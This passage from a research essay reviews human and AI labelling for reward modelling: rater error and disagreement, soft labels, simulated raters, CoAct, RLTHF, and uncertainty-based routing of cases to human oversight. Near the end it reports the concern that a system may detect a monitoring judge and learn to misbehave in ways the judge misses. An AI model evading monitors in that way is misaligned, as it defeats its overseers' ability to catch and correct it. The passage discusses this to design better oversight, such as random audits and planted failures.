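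Voting removed few of these mistakes. In a later round, single workers were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences. If their mistakes were independent and the sentences equally hard, a majority vote of five workers would be right about 83% of the time. The majority vote in the first round was right only 71.3% of the time, so the workers probably shared many of their mistakes.

Such mistakes remove much of the advantage of targeting uncertain sentences. A perfect rater's label on one of the 280 uncertain sentences would provide 0.97 bits of information about whether the model's verdict is right, about twice the 0.47 bits from a label on a random sentence. At the workers' actual accuracy, and assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the figures are 0.13 and 0.10 bits.

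Better labels would help more here than better selection. When Jain and colleagues showed workers the search results and quotations the model had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, the majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. That raises the information per label to 0.36 bits. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made individual workers more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Later, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and adding the model's verdict and confidence made results worse.

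### How often raters agree

Preference comparisons usually have no answer key, so researchers measure how often raters agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 comparisons) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), each with three to five raters per comparison. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

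Raters still disagree when they have training and instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes pairs of raters who had a scoring guide, a model answer and half an hour of training. On a five-point scale, they gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a trained expert group and an external group gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 comparisons. They chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so most of their disagreement was about whether to call a tie.

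Raters don't seem to disagree more on comparisons where reward models predict a small difference in reward. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small predicted difference identifies pairs on which raters have strong and opposite preferences. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for the standard reward models, slightly worse than guessing. A rule that selects predictions near 50% would therefore find no more of these contested pairs than random selection. They didn't test disagreement within an ensemble, which might behave differently. So the evidence that the same cases are hard for models and people is stronger for factual questions than for preferences.

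### What the label should be

Some bad labels are simple mistakes. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, found a conversation in Anthropic's published data in which a model explains how to make a petrol bomb, with a rating that means "rarely harmful". A second look would correct this mistake, and the model should be trained on the corrected label. Keeping the mistaken label as a minority vote would teach the model to be uncertain about a case that has a clear answer.

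Other disagreements reflect real differences between raters. When Zhang and colleagues examined samples of contested pairs, the most common cause was response length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. About a fifth of the pairs involved prompts that people could reasonably read in different ways. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively. If one rater wants a short answer and another a long one, neither has made a mistake, so the label should keep the spread of votes as a probability. For an ambiguous prompt, finding out what the user meant may be even better.

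Votes are unreliable when raters don't know enough to judge the answer. Six people who don't know a drug's side effects may all choose the response that sounds more confident, a preference that reward models already learn. In such cases, the label should come from an expert who has seen the evidence. If experts still disagree after discussing it, their votes are also worth keeping as a probability.

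A split vote alone doesn't show whether a rater made a mistake or the raters have different values. Asking raters for a short reason would help. So would showing some cases to the same person twice, because the disagreement should persist after a second reading only if it comes from a difference in values.

### Four votes out of six

Liu gives the example of six people reviewing a text, four of whom call it toxic. The usual practice is to train on the majority label, "toxic". The alternative is to train on a label of 67%. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of $q$, the log penalties for the two labels are

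$$-\ln q\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac23\ln q-\tfrac13\ln(1-q)$$

| Model's probability of "toxic" | Penalty with the label "toxic" | Penalty with the label 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.54 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards 100%, while training on the 67% label pushes it towards 67%, where the penalty is lowest. If the model learns to assign 99% to many texts like this one, but a new rater agrees only two times in three, it is overconfident by 32 points. Training on the six votes separately has the same effect as training on the 67% label, because the average penalty is the same.

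The 67% estimates the share of similar raters who would call the text toxic, though Liu interprets it as the chance that the text is toxic. With six votes, the estimate has a standard error of 19 points. These errors average out over many texts, so a model would learn the same average from one vote on each of 600 texts as from six votes on each of 100. Single votes would cover more texts but wouldn't show which ones people disagree about.

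Keeping every vote is not enough if the model can't distinguish a split among raters from a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on all the votes instead of the majority label. On MultiPref, this lowered the average predicted preference from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and the models got no better at detecting contested pairs. A standard reward model gives each response one number, so it can represent a split only by giving both responses similar rewards, which is also how it represents a tie.

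Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. The AUROC for detecting contested pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy. Detection is still weak, but it could help a selection rule skip comparisons that one more vote would not settle.

### What a simulated rater leaves out

Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues reported that targeted labeling required far fewer labels, but their experiments used reward models in place of people. These simulated raters reproduce the average preferences in their training data, with random noise that grows as two responses get closer in reward.

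Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when people are split as when they agree. A simulated rater built on such a model would therefore give consistent labels on many comparisons where real raters would contradict each other. It also doesn't reproduce the effects of fatigue or of a particular person's uneven knowledge, such as knowing less about medicine than about cooking.

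Language models used as raters have preferences of their own. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% of comparisons and with the external group on 44%. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model judge on cases where human raters had split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused. The judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, a model judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked what the user meant and 8.5 to responses that covered several meanings. Training on such scores would discourage the clarifying questions that could remove the uncertainty.

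Yu, Lin and colleagues, in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, chose the kind of feedback according to the model's uncertainty. The model received critiques on the third of problems with the lowest uncertainty, rewritten answers on the middle third and comparisons on the highest third. GPT-4 gave the model trained this way with direct preference optimisation (DPO) an average score of 4.16, against 3.69 when the kinds of feedback were assigned at random. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than people, supplied all the feedback. People may find it much easier to compare two answers to a hard question than to rewrite one, which would strengthen the case for comparisons, or they may be unable to do either.

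Simulated raters can show whether a selection rule finds informative cases when labels are equally reliable on all cases. Such a test doesn't show whether the rule still helps when labels are less reliable on the cases it selects. The 0.13 bits in the fact-checking example suggest that the loss from less reliable labels could be large.

### Sharing the labelling with a model

If people are scarce, a model can label the easy cases itself. *CoAct* does this in rounds:

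1. The model writes eight responses to each question. A response with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one.
2. If too few responses share the most common answer, the pair counts as uncertain. The threshold works best at about half of the eight. The most uncertain pairs go to the rater.
3. The rater also receives some of the confident pairs, those whose questions are furthest, in the model's activations, from questions it has verifiably answered correctly.
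4. The model trains on the rater's labels and on its own labels for the remaining confident pairs. It also writes new questions similar to those it got right, and labels those.

The rater labels 300 pairs per round. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct) after four rounds.

| Test | Before training | 300 random pairs per round | *CoAct*, rater's labels only | *CoAct*, all labels |
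|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

Choosing the rater's pairs carefully made a clear difference only in physics. On the two mathematics tests, most of the advantage over random selection came from the labels and questions that the model itself supplied.

The search for confident mistakes in step 3 worked well. In the last round, 83% to 87% of the confident pairs it selected were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the rule instead took the least consistent of the confident pairs. The search is one of the few selection rules designed to find the consistent errors that measures of disagreement miss.

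*CoAct* also includes a proof about mixed labels. If the rater supplies $N_r$ correct labels and the model adds $N_m$ labels with an error rate of $\epsilon$, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_m(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_r}}$$

With 300 labels from the rater and 3,000 from the model, the factor is 2.1 if 20% of the model's labels are wrong and 1.2 if 40% are. But the proof assumes that the model's errors are random. Consistent errors would all skew the result in the same direction, so they could do more harm than the formula predicts.

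The rater in these experiments was GPT-5, which had the answer key. Removing the key made little difference, so *CoAct* concludes that strong models can substitute for people. This conclusion is reasonable for mathematics and physics problems with definite answers, but the experiments provide no evidence about contested preferences.

In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every comparison, a reward model learns from those labels, and people check the comparisons where the reward model gives little support to the label. Software automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. On two public datasets, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting labels outperformed models trained on all the human labels, perhaps because some of the human labels were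 wrong.

### Choosing the rater

A label on a hard case is more informative when the rater can judge that case well. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes models in which each rater has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference in the usual preference formula. For a reward difference of 1, a rater with $\beta=1$ picks the better response 73% of the time and a rater with $\beta=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. The second rater's label gives only 30% as much information about the reward, because the information from a comparison is proportional to $\beta^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of picking the better response.

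A person may be reliable about programming but not about poetry, so newer versions let $\beta$ depend on the topic. Dual active learning then chooses the comparison and the rater together, using the D-optimal criterion that other methods apply to comparisons alone. All these models measure people against a single shared reward, so someone with unusual but consistent values would look unreliable, and the software would stop asking them. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of whose preferences to estimate as the central statistical problem.

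Dropping the weakest raters can also harm calibration. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the verdicts of up to 174 AI judges and reward models and calibrated the result on labelled comparisons. On RewardBench 2, using all the judges gave a lower log penalty (0.006) than using the five most accurate (0.013). Disagreement from weak judges helped identify the difficult items, and a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time if the software reverses its verdicts. People cost far more than AI judges, so asking 174 of them is impractical. But if several people have already labelled a case, there is good reason to keep all their votes and weight them by reliability.

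### Directing human attention by uncertainty

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for supervising very capable AI systems. People can't check everything such a system does, so a cheaper AI judge would assess each action and refer the cases it is unsure about. These could go to a more expensive AI judge first and to people last. During training, the same uncertainty would help find the situations where the system most needs more feedback. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already suggested using reports of low confidence to trigger more human oversight.

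The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues supports, on a small scale, asking people to label the cases a model finds uncertain. Passing 15% of the sentences to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they saw the evidence. Choosing the sentences at random would have lowered accuracy, because the workers were less accurate than the model on most sentences.

In the same experiment, the plan missed about half of the model's errors. The model was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. About 111 of them were among the 280 sent to people, but the other 125 were above the confidence threshold, so nobody reviewed them. Even perfect reviewers would have brought overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

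The problem could be worse with a system that works against its supervisors. Shah and colleagues warn that such a system may detect that a judge is monitoring it and adapt its behaviour. If training penalises whatever the judge flags, the system may learn to behave badly in ways the judge misses. They also note that standard active learning often does not find adversarial failures like these.

Auditing a random share of the confident cases would at least measure the problem, but only if the auditors are more accurate than the model. A 5% audit of the 1,638 confident sentences would cover 82, of which the model got about six wrong. If crowd workers did the audit and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would dispute about 19 of the 82 verdicts and be wrong in about 13 of those disputes. The best raters may therefore be more useful on the audit than on the uncertain cases. Xu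 and colleagues include an audit of this kind, in which people check fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons from the confident region.

Another remedy is to choose cases for human review by their stakes, whatever the model's confidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine when a human should decide. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system whose AI agents often called in clinicians even when the agents were more than 90% confident, mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical. This approach catches confident errors in dangerous cases, provided the agents recognise the danger. It is also limited by reviewers' time, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) lists as open questions which cases should be reviewed first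 and who should review them.

Shah and colleagues also suggest testing the judge with planted failures, made by altering real outputs slightly so that the judge can't tell they were planted. A random audit would need thousands of cases to find an error that occurs once in a thousand, whereas a planted test can include as many errors as the testers want, though only of the kinds they have thought to plant.
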